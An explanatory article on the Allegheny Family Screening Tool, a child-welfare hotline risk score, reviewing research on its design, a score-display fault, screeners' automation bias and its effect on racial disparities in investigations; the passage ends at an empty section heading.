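# The Allegheny Family Screening Tool as a Case in Algorithmic Fairness Research

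## What is the Allegheny tool, and why did fairness researchers choose it?

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) is a statistical model that helps child-protection hotline staff decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. The hotline serves Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has about 1.2 million residents and includes Pittsburgh. Since August 2016, staff have run the tool on each report, or *referral*, to get a score from 1 to 20. A higher score means a higher predicted chance that a court will remove a child from home and put the child in foster care within two years, an outcome called *placement*. The tool has since become a standard example in research on algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated scores treat groups of people equitably, and in research on how people work with such scores.

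The project began in 2014, when the county asked for proposals on how to make better use of its records. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county awarded the contract to a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. The team included Emily Putnam-Hornstein, then at the University of Southern California, who later co-wrote the technical report on the tool's second version and two of the main research papers about the tool.

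### From the call to the decision

*Can an Algorithm Tell When Kids Are in Danger?* (Hurley, 2018) opens with a hotline call from the Wednesday after Thanksgiving 2016, in which a preschool teacher reported something a three-year-old girl had said about a man. Under Pennsylvania law, staff first sort such referrals into two categories. Child Protective Services referrals allege abuse as state law defines it, such as physical or sexual abuse, and the county must investigate every one. General Protective Services referrals mostly allege neglect, and the county can decide whether to investigate them. The tool's score matters only for these discretionary cases.

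These calls are the large majority. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that, in the records it analysed, the most common allegations in this group were inadequate physical care and a caregiver's substance abuse. Truancy and poor housing were less common. Screeners sent 44% of the calls for investigation. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) counted more than 10,000 such calls in 2016 and noted that some result from poverty and don't indicate abuse.

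The caseworker who takes the call questions the caller and searches the county's data warehouse for the children and adults involved. The caseworker then rates the case for risk and for immediate safety, each on a three-point scale, before running the tool. A supervisor reviews the file, including the score, and decides whether to *screen in* the referral (send it for investigation) or *screen it out* (close it without investigation). "Screeners" here means both the caseworkers who recommend and the supervisors who decide.

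If the supervisor screens the referral in, an investigator from a different office visits the home and has 60 days to reach a conclusion. Investigators never see the score. The county adopted that rule after an ethical review it commissioned before launch warned that a high score might bias an investigator toward confirming it.

### How the score works

Version 1, in use from August 2016 to November 2018, had two models. The placement model estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years if the county screened the referral in. The re-referral model estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if the county screened it out. Each model ranked children by estimated probability and divided the ranking into 20 equal groups, so a score of 20 meant the 5% with the highest estimated risk. Because the score is a rank rather than a probability,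 two children who both score 19 can differ more in estimated risk than a child who scores 6 and a child who scores 10.

Every child on a referral received a placement score and a re-referral score, but the screener saw only the highest score among all the children. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, give an example with two children. The older scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, and the younger scores 7 and 11, so the screen shows 15. According to Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, the display labelled scores of 15 and above "high risk" and scores from 10 to 14 "medium". This family would be labelled high risk because of the older child's chance of being referred again, though the placement scores alone would have given it a 12 and a "medium"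 label.

A placement score of 18 or more brought up a different screen with a *mandatory screen-in* flag. If the younger child in the example had scored 18 for placement instead of 7, the flag would have applied to the whole referral. A supervisor could still override the flag by documenting a reason.

Because a referral takes the highest score among its children, larger families are more likely to be flagged. By construction, about 15% of child records score 18 or more, and one such child is enough to flag a referral. If the scores of three siblings were independent, the chance of at least one reaching 18 would be 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. Siblings' scores are correlated, so the real effect is smaller. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that referrals involving Black children tend to list more children.

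Version 2 replaced the first in late 2018. The builders dropped the re-referral model, partly because its high scores could reflect custody disputes with frequent calls, and partly because reporting is the most racially disproportionate step in the process. They added birth records and the allegations, which version 1 had ignored, so the tool's score and the caseworker's judgment had been based on largely different evidence. They also removed public-benefit records, such as food stamps and cash assistance. Vaithianathan and colleagues gave a technical reason for this: the data had changed and no longer matched the data used to train the model. The predictors still include measures of poverty, such as whether Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the child's birth, and several bands of the poverty rate.

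Version 3, which came into use in July 2019, also changed what screeners see. A "high-risk protocol" replaced the old flag and applies when a child scores above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger; it covered 24% of referrals. A "low-risk protocol" recommended screening out when no score exceeded 10 and every child was at least 12, but it covered only 4% of referrals. When either protocol applies, screeners see its label instead of the score. By April 2024, when the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reviewed the research on the tool, the county had widened the low-risk protocol to include scores up to 12 and children as young as 7. Rittenhouse and colleagues still described Version 3 as the most recent in 2026.

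### The 2018 fairness paper

The tool's builders introduced it to the fairness literature in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018), presented at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (now FAccT). Their data contained 76,964 records from April 2010 to July 2014, one for each child on each referral, with more than 800 variables. They could use only the 46,503 records of children whose referrals the county had screened in, because nobody can observe whether a screened-out child would have entered foster care after an investigation. Because of this limitation, which researchers call the selective labels problem, the accuracy figures describe only the investigated children, even though the tool is meant to score every referred child.

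The paper's main measure of accuracy was the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen child who later entered foster care has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not. Random guessing would give 0.5. A close copy of version 1 reached 0.74, and the best of the newer methods, a combination of many decision trees called XGBoost, reached 0.80. But when the builders compared methods again for version 2, XGBoost and a much simpler weighted formula both reached about 0.76, and they chose the formula because it was easier to maintain.

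A tool with an AUC of 0.74 can still make many wrong predictions. About 13% of the investigated children entered foster care within two years, or 130 of every 1,000. With the cutoff set at the riskiest quarter, the copy of version 1 flagged 54% of these children (the *true positive rate*), or 70 of the 130. It also flagged 20% of the other children (the *false positive rate*), or 174 of the 870. Roughly seven in ten of the flagged children therefore did not enter foster care in that time. Investigating their cases may still have been useful, since a family may need help even if no child is removed.

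The paper also discloses two mistakes that inflated the accuracy figures published at launch. Siblings from the same referral appeared in both the training data and the test data, and the team chose the model's 71 predictors using all the data, including the test cases.

The paper's first test on race was *calibration*, which requires that children with the same score be placed in foster care at the same rate, whatever their group. Version 1 failed this test at the top of the scale. About 50 of every 100 Black children who scored 20 entered foster care, compared with about 30 of every 100 white children. A white child who scored 20 had about the same risk as a Black child who scored 18. The tool therefore overstated the risk of white children relative to Black children, which is the opposite of what many people would expect of a biased algorithm. But the test treats placement as an accurate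 measure of risk. The same gap would appear if caseworkers and judges removed Black children more readily than white children from equally dangerous homes.

*Error-rate balance*, by contrast, requires that among children who never enter foster care, the tool flag the same share in each group. The paper found considerable differences at the cutoff, with the highest false positive rate for mixed-race children. Some imbalance of this sort is unavoidable, as a small example shows. Suppose a score has two levels, and in both groups half of the "high" children and a tenth of the "low" children enter foster care, so the score is perfectly calibrated. Group A has 50 high and 50 low children, and group B has 20 high and 80 low. In group A, 70 children never enter foster care and 25 of them scored high, a false positive rate of 36%. In group B, 82 never enter and 10 of them scored high, a rate of 12%.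 Children at the same level of risk are treated the same in both groups, but the rates differ because placement is more common in group A. Forcing the rates to match would break the calibration.

Later studies of the county mostly use a simpler measure, the *screening gap*, which is the screen-in rate for Black children minus the rate for white children, in percentage points. If screeners screen in 60 of 100 Black children and 50 of 100 white children for investigation, the gap is 10 points. Calculating the gap requires no assumption about placement, but without one, the measure can't separate an unjustified difference from a difference in need.

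Perhaps the most consequential finding in the paper was about how staff used the score. In 11,157 referrals since launch, screeners had investigated more than a quarter of cases even at the lowest scores, and supervisors had overridden nearly one in four mandatory flags. Decisions followed the caseworkers' own ratings much more closely than the score. Chouldechova and colleagues concluded that fairness is "a process property, not just a model property". Even a perfectly calibrated score does not make decisions more equitable if staff disregard it, and nobody yet knew whether their departures from the score made matters better or worse.

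### Eubanks's objection and the county's reply

The same paper proposes an "oracle test", in which one imagines a model that predicts every placement without error and considers which worries remain. The best-known criticism of the tool would remain. It comes from the political scientist Virginia Eubanks (2018), who described sitting beside a screener in the call centre in late 2016 in *A Child Abuse Prediction Model Fails Poor Families*, an excerpt in *Wired* from her book *Automating Inequality*. She argues that the county's data warehouse records families' use of public services but not the parenting support that other families pay for privately, so the same trouble at home can raise one family's score and leave another's unchanged. NCCPR (2019), an advocacy group critical of the child-welfare system, quotes the book's line that the model "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting".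 By Eubanks's count, a quarter of the variables in version 1 measured poverty directly.

The county answered on 31 January 2018 that the piece contained "numerous inaccuracies", and Eubanks (2018) responded point by point two weeks later. The county rejected the charge that the tool targets the poor. Eubanks quoted Erin Dalton, who ran the county's research office, as telling her, "We definitely oversample the poor", though Dalton had added that the data could still help to protect children. Eubanks also read the county's own statement as implying that using public services raised the scores of 55% of families. Chouldechova and colleagues had tested for predictive bias by poverty status and found no strong sign of it. Their test doesn't answer Eubanks's charge, because a model can predict placements equally well for rich and poor families even if the system that orders the placements watches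 the poor more closely.

The two sides also disagreed about whether a high score "automatically triggers" an investigation. The county called this false, but an earlier version of its Department of Human Services page on the tool stated that allegations at the highest scores "must be investigated". Both descriptions fit a default that a supervisor can cancel. Eubanks had a weaker case for treating the county's figure for cancelled flags, 30%, as an error rate, because a cancellation shows that a supervisor disagreed with the score but not which of them was right.

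Her demand for openness may have had more effect. She had asked for the weights of the variables and the builders had refused, but the weights were available on request by April 2019, according to the version 2 report.

### Why the case spread

Many agencies have bought or built risk models. Cheng and colleagues recount that Los Angeles County and Illinois tried private products and dropped them because they had high error rates and outsiders could not inspect how they worked. Researchers could study Allegheny County's tool, largely because of the records the county happened to keep. Its data warehouse dates from 1998 and links child-welfare files to jail, probation and behavioural-health records, so researchers can calculate the score the tool would have given to a referral made before it existed. Rittenhouse and colleagues have such scores back to January 2013, which lets them compare decisions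 on similar cases with and without the tool.

For that comparison, researchers can use the August 2016 launch as the dividing date, and the abuse referrals that the county must investigate anyway as a group that the score could not have affected. The dividing date is slightly imperfect because the mix of referrals was already shifting. At the end of 2014, Pennsylvania had widened the range of people who must report suspected abuse.

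The county also published a great deal about the tool. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) collects eight documents, including the methods for both versions. The county commissioned outside evaluations and gave access to critics and academics, including Eubanks. Cheng and colleagues received records on 39,429 children and observed or interviewed 13 hotline staff. They note that other agencies are often reluctant to share even public information. Researchers also studied a technical fault that had shown screeners the wrong scores.

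The main papers followed over eight years: Chouldechova and colleagues in 2018; Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues on the faulty scores in 2020; Cheng and colleagues and two interview studies in 2022; the audit *The Devil is in the Details* in 2023; and Rittenhouse and colleagues in July 2026. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan co-wrote the first and the last. An agency this willing to expose its mistakes is probably also unusual in how it runs its hotline, so results from Pittsburgh may not apply to counties that keep their models closed.

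## Do screeners notice when the score is wrong?

Chouldechova and colleagues left open whether hotline staff were right to depart from the score. For more than two years, a computing fault sometimes made the tool display the wrong score. This later let researchers study the question by comparing the *shown score*, which screeners saw, with the *assessed score*, which the model should have given.

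People can misuse automated advice in two opposite ways. *Automation bias* means following a machine's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission) or to act on a false alarm (an error of commission). *Algorithm aversion* means ignoring a machine's advice even where it would help, often after seeing it make a mistake. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) looked for both in the hotline's records.

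### What went wrong with the scores

The main fault was that live database queries returned zeros in place of the correct values. A parent with three earlier referrals could appear to have none. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes a coding error that would have this effect. Queries for some of the tool's variables searched the tables where the county stores finished records, but during a call the data are still in temporary tables. Before launch, the county had checked the software's scores against the researchers' own, using historical cases. The records for those cases had presumably reached the finished tables long before, so the test was unlikely to expose the error.

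A false zero usually lowered the score. It could also raise the score if the missing record would have lowered it, as public benefits records did for some families in version 1.

The 2020 study's data end in December 2017, but the fault lasted longer. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, date the repair to 1 February 2019. The Associated Press (2022), in *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns*, reported that the county had confirmed that the fault lasted more than two years.

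Wrong scores were common. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova reworked their 2020 analysis in a 2022 paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which gives counts for 10,946 referrals after the launch. The shown score was too low in 53% of them, too high in 24% and right in only 22%. Most errors were small, but a small error can change whether the mandatory screen-in flag appears. Of the 2,849 referrals that should have carried the flag, 1,958 did not. Only 41 referrals carried the flag without qualifying for it.

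The assessed score is also an imperfect standard. Researchers calculated it afterwards from finished records, and the county kept no snapshot of how complete those records were during the call. Details such as the alleged perpetrator's identity sometimes changed later. The assessed score may therefore reflect information that nobody had entered when the screener decided, although De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes had little effect on it.

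### The 2020 results

The team excluded referrals that had no score, that the county had to investigate by law, or that concerned families already under investigation, which left 11,802 referrals. The team then looked for errors of omission where the score shown was too low and errors of commission where it was too high.

A wrong score can mislead staff only if they use the scores, so the team first checked whether the tool had changed decisions. The overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45%, but the mix of cases screened in changed. Among referrals whose assessed score merited a flag, the rate rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after.

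The clearest result is for scores that were too low. Among referrals with a shown score of 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60% of the underestimated cases for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. If they had followed the shown score, the two rates would have been the same. When a case merited a flag, screeners were also about equally likely to send it for investigation whatever score they saw, even when the shown placement score was more than 12 points too low.

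The evidence that screeners notice errors is weaker for scores that were too high. Screeners investigated 66% of all referrals flagged as mandatory, but 57% of those flagged by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues interpret this as a sign that supervisors were more willing to override a wrong flag. But if the 2020 sample contained about as many wrong flags as the later paper's 41, the 57% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Below the highest scores, overestimated referrals were screened in at about the same rate as correctly scored ones with the same displayed score.

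The team also looked at what happened after the investigation. Investigators, who never see the score, can have a case "accepted for service", meaning the county opens a child-welfare case and offers the family help. Among investigated referrals with a shown score of 11 to 15, the county accepted more than half of the underestimated cases and 15% of the others. So the extra investigations were mostly of families that the county then judged to need help. But the comparison leaves out every family that screeners turned away, so it can't show how many serious cases they missed partly because the score was falsely low.

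### The 2022 regression

The 2022 paper covers the same period, January 2015 to December 2017, but reports much higher screen-in rates. They were 63% before the launch and 57% after it, compared with about 45% for both in the 2020 paper. Fogliato and colleagues do not explain the difference. Both papers describe similar exclusions, so the exclusions don't obviously account for it.

One possible explanation is the *field screen*, a home visit that staff can make before deciding whether to investigate. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) lists it as a third option beside screening in and screening out. If the 2022 paper counted field screens as screen-ins, its screen-in rates would be higher. They might also fall after the launch, because the county stopped requiring field screens for families whose youngest child was between four and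 six.

The acceptance figures fit this guess. In the 2020 paper, the county screened in 45% of referrals after the launch and accepted 21% of those. In the 2022 paper, it screened in 57% and accepted 17% of those. Accepted cases therefore make up between 9% and 10% of all referrals in both papers, so the additional screen-ins in the 2022 paper seem to have led to very few accepted cases, as one would expect if they were visits that ended without an investigation. Neither paper confirms this, so it is safest to compare rates only within a paper.

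The main advance of the 2022 paper is a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature of a case multiplies the odds of a screen-in when the other features stay the same. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 75% chance is odds of 3. The model includes the assessed score, whether that score merited a flag, whether the referral came before or after the launch, the month, the call worker and the type of allegation. Four more terms mark the errors. Raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives the multiplier, so a coefficient of 0.530 multiplies the odds by 1.70.

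| What the screen showed | Coefficient | Odds of screen-in multiplied by | 95% interval for the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score too low | +0.530 | 1.70 | 1.52 to 1.90 |
| Score too high | +0.174 | 1.19 | 1.07 to 1.32 |
| Flag missing | −0.220 | 0.80 | 0.69 to 0.93 |
| Flag shown by mistake | +0.721 | 2.06 | 0.98 to 4.32 |

A case whose shown score was too low had a 63% chance of investigation, compared with 50% for an otherwise similar case.

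When a case had a missing flag and a score that was too low, screeners investigated it more often than the model would predict for a correctly scored case. The coefficients for the two errors sum to +0.310, which multiplies the odds of investigation by 1.36. This applies to 86% of the cases with a missing flag. On its own, the coefficient for a missing flag is negative, which looks like automation bias because it suggests that screeners let some cases go when no flag appeared.

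The coefficient for a mistaken flag is the largest in the table but also the least certain, because it depends on 41 cases. Its interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. When screeners investigated such cases, the county was less likely to offer services or reopen an old case. Fogliato and colleagues call this a hint that the flag caused needless investigations. That would be compatible with the 57% in the earlier paper, because supervisors may have cancelled wrong flags more often than right ones and still investigated more of these families than they would have without a flag.

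### Correcting the score or ignoring it

The +0.530 probably reflects differences between the underestimated cases and the others that the assessed score missed. It can't measure how well screeners corrected low scores. The model compares cases with the same assessed score, so if screeners had seen through every error, an underestimated case would have had the same odds of investigation as a correctly scored one, and the coefficient would have been zero. If screeners had been misled by the low score, and the cases were otherwise alike, the coefficient would have been negative. It is hard to see how a falsely low score could make an investigation more likely.

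Fogliato and colleagues accept that the errors were not random. They trained two models to predict the size of the error from other facts about the case, and both did substantially better than chance. False zeros would be expected to produce this pattern, because they greatly change the score of a family with many records but don't affect the score of a family with none. The underestimated cases also seem to have been more serious. Once screeners had sent them for investigation, their odds of leading to services or a reopened case were 2.8 times those of comparable cases with correct scores.

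The team therefore concludes that the regression on screening decisions can't by itself establish automation bias, but can show that screeners did not follow the score indiscriminately. That seems right, but the false scores could still have done a good deal of harm. Suppose that screeners with correct scores would have investigated 75% of the underestimated cases, because they were more serious, and 50% of the other cases with the same assessed score. If the false scores lowered the 75% to 63%, the regression would still give a coefficient of about +0.53, even though screeners had missed 12 of every 100 underestimated cases.

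Another problem is that a screener who never looked at the score would also investigate underestimated cases more often, just by judging the call and the records. Some staff may have come close to ignoring the score. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises surveys from the tool's first seven months, in which only half of the screeners said they were confident in its ability to assess risk, and 11% said they always used it. In late 2017, when the hotline was short of staff, screeners sorted calls into piles by apparent seriousness before running the tool, and some calls from the least serious pile turned out a week or two later to have high scores.

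But complete indifference among screeners doesn't fit how their decisions changed when the tool launched. In the 2022 data, the screen-in rate for cases that merited a flag rose from 65% to 77%, while the rate for all other cases fell from 61% to 49%. The rise is surprising because most of the cases that merited a flag never displayed one. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most of them still displayed fairly high scores. They also suggest that the tool may have led staff to pay more attention to a family's history in the records. If so, the tool influenced decisions even where its score was wrong.

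Screeners did not know about the fault, according to Cheng and Chouldechova. Nearly three-quarters of those surveyed said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. But a score can seem wrong for many reasons, and nobody has matched these impressions to the faulty cases. More than 60% rarely or never searched the records again after a high score, mostly because they had already searched them or because the score used the same data. The reading they did before seeing a score was probably their protection against a bad one.

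### Why they could do without a correct score

De-Arteaga and colleagues give two main reasons why screeners could make up for the errors. The fault affected the tool's inputs but not the county's records, so a screener who opened the file could still see the earlier referrals that the tool had counted as zero. Many screeners had also done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to judge a file without a score.

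The tool also showed only a score, without the facts behind it. A list of those facts might have exposed the fault on the first day, since a screener who had just read about three earlier referrals would have seen the number listed as zero. But the team warns that screeners might instead have trusted the list and stopped reading the records, which would have removed the means of catching the error.

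If the explanation from experience is right, staff turnover is a worry, because new caseworkers learn the job with a score on the screen. Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova tested whether this matters. They divided 76 screeners into three groups: 11 seniors, who each handled at least 300 referrals before the launch and 300 after it; 16 juniors, who started after the launch and each handled at least 300; and 49 temporary or occasional staff. Between December 2016 and December 2019, these screeners handled 28,736 discretionary referrals and screened in 42% of them.

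Junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely than senior screeners. When other features of the case were the same, each extra point on the shown score raised the chance of a screen-in by 0.8 percentage points for a senior and 1.1 for a junior. Over the whole scale from 1 to 20, that adds up to about 15 percentage points for seniors and 21 for juniors. Seniors also screened in more cases at every score. This may reflect their judgment or the cases they received, since supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff.

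The groups responded to wrong scores in nearly the same way. Among referrals without a flag, the screen-in rate was higher when the displayed score was too low than when the same score was correct, by 14 points for seniors, 15 for juniors and 14 for temporary staff. This similarity counts against the idea that only people trained without the tool can make up for its errors, and it makes access to the records the more convincing explanation. The comparison isn't a clean test, because the juniors worked alongside seniors and a supervisor reviewed every recommendation. Cheng and Chouldechova also had no good measure of whether a decision was right, so they compare the groups' decisions without assessing which group decided better.

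Scores that were too high had a different effect. In this study, screeners investigated overestimated cases about 4 points less often than correctly scored cases with the same *shown* score. In the 2022 regression, they investigated them slightly more often than those with the same *assessed* score. Together, these results suggest that screeners partly corrected for the error but were still somewhat influenced by the false score. Cheng and Chouldechova offer two possible reasons: a score that is too high may be harder to detect, or staff may worry more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family unnecessarily.

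## Does the tool widen or narrow racial disparities?

Screeners often depart from the score, so a racial gap in the scores may not produce an equal gap in investigations. Whether the tool widens or narrows disparities therefore depends on the comparison. Researchers can compare screeners' decisions with those that would have followed from a *tool-alone policy*, a hypothetical rule that the county has never used. They can also compare screeners who have the tool with screeners before its launch in August 2016, who had only the records. The gap is clearly smaller for screeners with the tool than it would be under the score alone, but it is much less certain that it is smaller than before the launch.

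### Screeners compared with the score alone

Cheng and colleagues analyzed 51,750 records from August 2016 to May 2018, one for each child on each referral. They calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated every referral scoring 15 or more and closed the rest. This policy would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Screeners using the tool actually screened in 62% of Black children and 53% of white children, a gap of 9 points.

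The screeners disagreed with the score in both directions. Out of every 100 Black children, they closed the cases of 22 whom the score would have sent for investigation, and investigated 13 whom it would have screened out. Out of every 100 white children, the figures were about 18 and 20. (The paper's text gives the last figure as 29.5%, but its totals imply 19.5%.)

Screeners were not more sceptical of high scores for Black children. They closed 31% of the high-scoring cases involving Black children and 35% of those involving white children. The gap narrowed because more Black children had high scores, so overriding high scores at a similar rate in both groups spared more Black children an investigation. Following a score loosely will narrow its racial gap in this way, and deciding at random would eliminate it. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence of better judgment unless the decisions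 are also at least as accurate as the score.

The team based its own explanation on observing and interviewing nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021. Screeners said they weighed the whole file, and most thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public services. Black families tend to have more of this history, so giving it less weight could narrow the gap even if nobody considered race. In one case the researchers observed, a judge had asked the county to look into a family after a child's juvenile probation hearing. The family had several earlier referrals and had used public behavioural-health services more than 50 times. The caseworker predicted a high score, and the tool gave a 20. The caseworker still wanted to close the referral because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would have served no purpose.

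Five caseworkers said they considered race to allow for bias among people who report families. One supervisor called the narrower gap "not the intention, just the outcome", which fits the override rates better. The interviews also took place about three years after the decisions they are meant to explain. Before asking staff how they kept their decisions fair, the researchers had shown them figures on the disparities.

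### The corrected data

On 19 April 2022, shortly before the conference at which the paper appeared, county employees told the team that the county used different data for its own analysis. The team's data had problems, including errors in the variable that identified each child. The county sent new files on 27 April, and two days later *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reported the results of rerunning the analysis. The number of records fell to 35,697. The main finding held, with a gap of 17.9 points for the tool alone and 7.1 for screeners using it.

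The finding on accuracy did not hold after the data were corrected. The team had counted a screen-in as accurate if the child entered foster care within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months, and a screen-out as accurate if neither happened. In the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the screeners for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the screeners for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

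All of these accuracy figures are low, given that a coin toss would be right half the time, but this is partly because of how accuracy is measured. The original paper's figures imply that about 78% of the children met neither condition, so a county that closed every referral without investigating would have been "accurate" for 78% of them. The measure therefore favours investigating less. In the corrected data, the screeners' screen-in rate was about 47% instead of 58%, while the tool-alone rate hardly changed, which probably accounts for much of the reversal.

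The lower rate also weakens the case for a cutoff of 15. Cheng and colleagues chose it because the display labels such scores "high risk" and because it would have led to about as many investigations as the screeners ordered. On the corrected data, it screens in 58% of children, compared with the screeners' 47%. In the original analysis, a cutoff of 15 also produced the second-largest gap of any cutoff from 10 upward.

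A much stricter rule would investigate only children with a mandatory screen-in flag. On the corrected data, that rule screens in 26% of all children, 32.5% of Black children, and 20.8% of white children. The 11.7-point gap between Black and white children is still well above the 7.1-point gap under the screeners' actual decisions. Black children would be 56% more likely than white children to be investigated under the flag rule, compared with 36% more likely under the cutoff of 15 and 16% more likely under the screeners' decisions.

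Fogliato and colleagues made a fairer comparison by having the tool alone screen in the same share of referrals as the screeners did. The tool would have screened in 66% of referrals involving a Black child and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 percentage points, compared with 9 for the screeners. The tool's gap is therefore wider even without the cutoff score of 15, though that cutoff probably exaggerates the difference between the tool and the screeners.

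### Screeners before and after the launch

Without the tool, the county's screeners would have made decisions with no score. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore call the tool-alone comparison "purely theoretical" and point out that nobody designed the tool to work without human supervision. They are right that the comparison can't show whether adopting the tool helped or harmed Black families, but it is still useful as a warning. Critics had suggested that an agency short of money might one day rely on the score alone, and the mandatory flag is already a partial step in that direction.

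Two of the before-and-after comparisons showed little or no change in the racial gap. In the corrected data of Stapleton and colleagues, screeners investigated 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children before the launch, and 50.2% and 43.1% after it, so the gap went from 7.8 points to 7.1. Fogliato and colleagues found that screen-in rates fell by 6 points both for referrals involving a Black child (from 68% to 62%) and for the others (from 59% to 53%), so the gap stayed at 9 points. Their regression also showed no significant change. Its main estimate is that the launch multiplied the relative odds of a screen-in for Black children by 0.97, but the 95% interval, from 0.63 to 1.47, is wide enough to include a moderate narrowing or widening.

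Rittenhouse and colleagues did find a narrowing. They used 79,725 discretionary referrals from January 2010 to September 2019 and a method called difference-in-differences:

effect on the gap = (Black rate after − Black rate before) − (white rate after − white rate before)

A referral counted as Black if it listed at least one Black child, and as white if it listed a white child and no Black children. The gap between Black and white referrals was 10.9 points before the launch and fell by 3.3 points afterwards. The team then compared referrals with the same version 3 score and similar allegations, reporters and children. Among these, the gap was 6.4 points before the launch and fell by 3.1 points afterwards.

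Subtracting the change for white families removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a shortage of investigators. The remainder measures the tool's effect only if the gap would have stayed the same without the tool. A separate county effort in 2016 to reduce racial bias would break this assumption, and so would an opioid crisis that mainly changed the calls about white families. The team adjusted for drug and alcohol concerns and found no consistent trend in the gap before the launch.

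The timing of the change is less reassuring. The gap dropped sharply in 2016 but widened again over the following years. It was already unusually small in the spring of 2016, before anyone used the tool, so something else may have caused part of that year's drop.

For removals, the team used abuse referrals as a control group because the score does not affect them. It subtracted the change in the racial gap among abuse referrals from the change among discretionary referrals. By this estimate, the gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, about half its earlier size. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% interval ranges from a reduction of about 3.5 points to roughly no change. The same control doesn't work for screening decisions, because screeners investigated all abuse referrals both before and after the launch.

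### How a disparate score could narrow the gap

Most of the narrowing that Rittenhouse and colleagues found was among referrals scoring 18 to 20. Before the launch, screeners investigated high-scoring referrals involving Black children about 9 percentage points more often than comparable ones involving white children. The launch reduced that difference by 6 percentage points, and the reduction lasted. The tool normally makes investigation the default in this range, so the most automatic part of the system seems to have narrowed the gap the most.

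This is compatible with the large gap for the tool alone, because a default can reduce disparities where screeners had been treating similar scores differently and increase them where they had not. Suppose that a third of Black children and a fifth of white children are flagged, and that screeners without the tool would investigate 75% of these Black children and 65% of these white children. If the default raises both rates to 85%, the overall screen-in rate rises by 3.3 points for Black children and 4 points for white children, and the gap narrows slightly. If screeners had instead investigated 75% of flagged children in both groups, the same default would have raised the overall rates by 3.3 and 2 points and widened the gap.

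The example also shows that a gap can narrow even when investigations of Black families do not fall. Rittenhouse and colleagues suggest that the tool mainly added high-risk white families to the pool. They measured how often a child entered foster care within six months after screeners closed a referral. This share fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of referrals for white families and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black families. They conclude that decisions improved for both groups, although this treats foster care as a sign that the family needed an investigation. Among the highest-risk referrals, the share that screeners investigated without a later removal rose.

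### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Records compared | Gap before | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Children, 2015 to May 2018 | 11.3 | 9.0 | −2.3 |
| Stapleton and colleagues | Children, same period, corrected data | 7.8 | 7.1 | −0.7 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Referrals, 2015 to 2017 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Referrals, 2010 to September 2019 | 10.9 | 7.6 | −3.3 |

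The corrected data and the 2026 paper show nearly the same gap after the launch but different gaps before it. The baseline for the corrected data covers only the 19 months before the launch, so the unusually small gap in the spring of 2016 affects it more than it affects the 2026 paper's baseline of six and a half years. The units also differ, so a family with four children counts four times in a study of children but once in a study of referrals.

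The period studied after the launch may matter as much. The three 2022 analyses cover only version 1, during the years when the computing fault hid most of the mandatory flags that should have appeared. If the default narrows the gap, studies of those years would find little effect. The 2026 paper also covers the repair and versions 2 and 3. This would explain why the reduction it found among high-scoring referrals lasted, but not why the overall gap widened again after 2016. In the regression by Fogliato and colleagues, the estimate for referrals that merited a flag also points toward a narrower gap, though chance could explain it.

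The authorship of the 2026 paper is another reason for some caution. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who helped to build the tool, disclose that they still work with the county and have interests in a data-analytics consulting company. Katherine Rittenhouse, the lead author, declares no such ties. The paper does report two unfavourable findings, the later widening of the gap and the weak significance of the removal result. Other researchers can request the data from the county, so an independent team could check how much the estimate depends on the choice of years.

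### The 2019 evaluation and the Colorado trial

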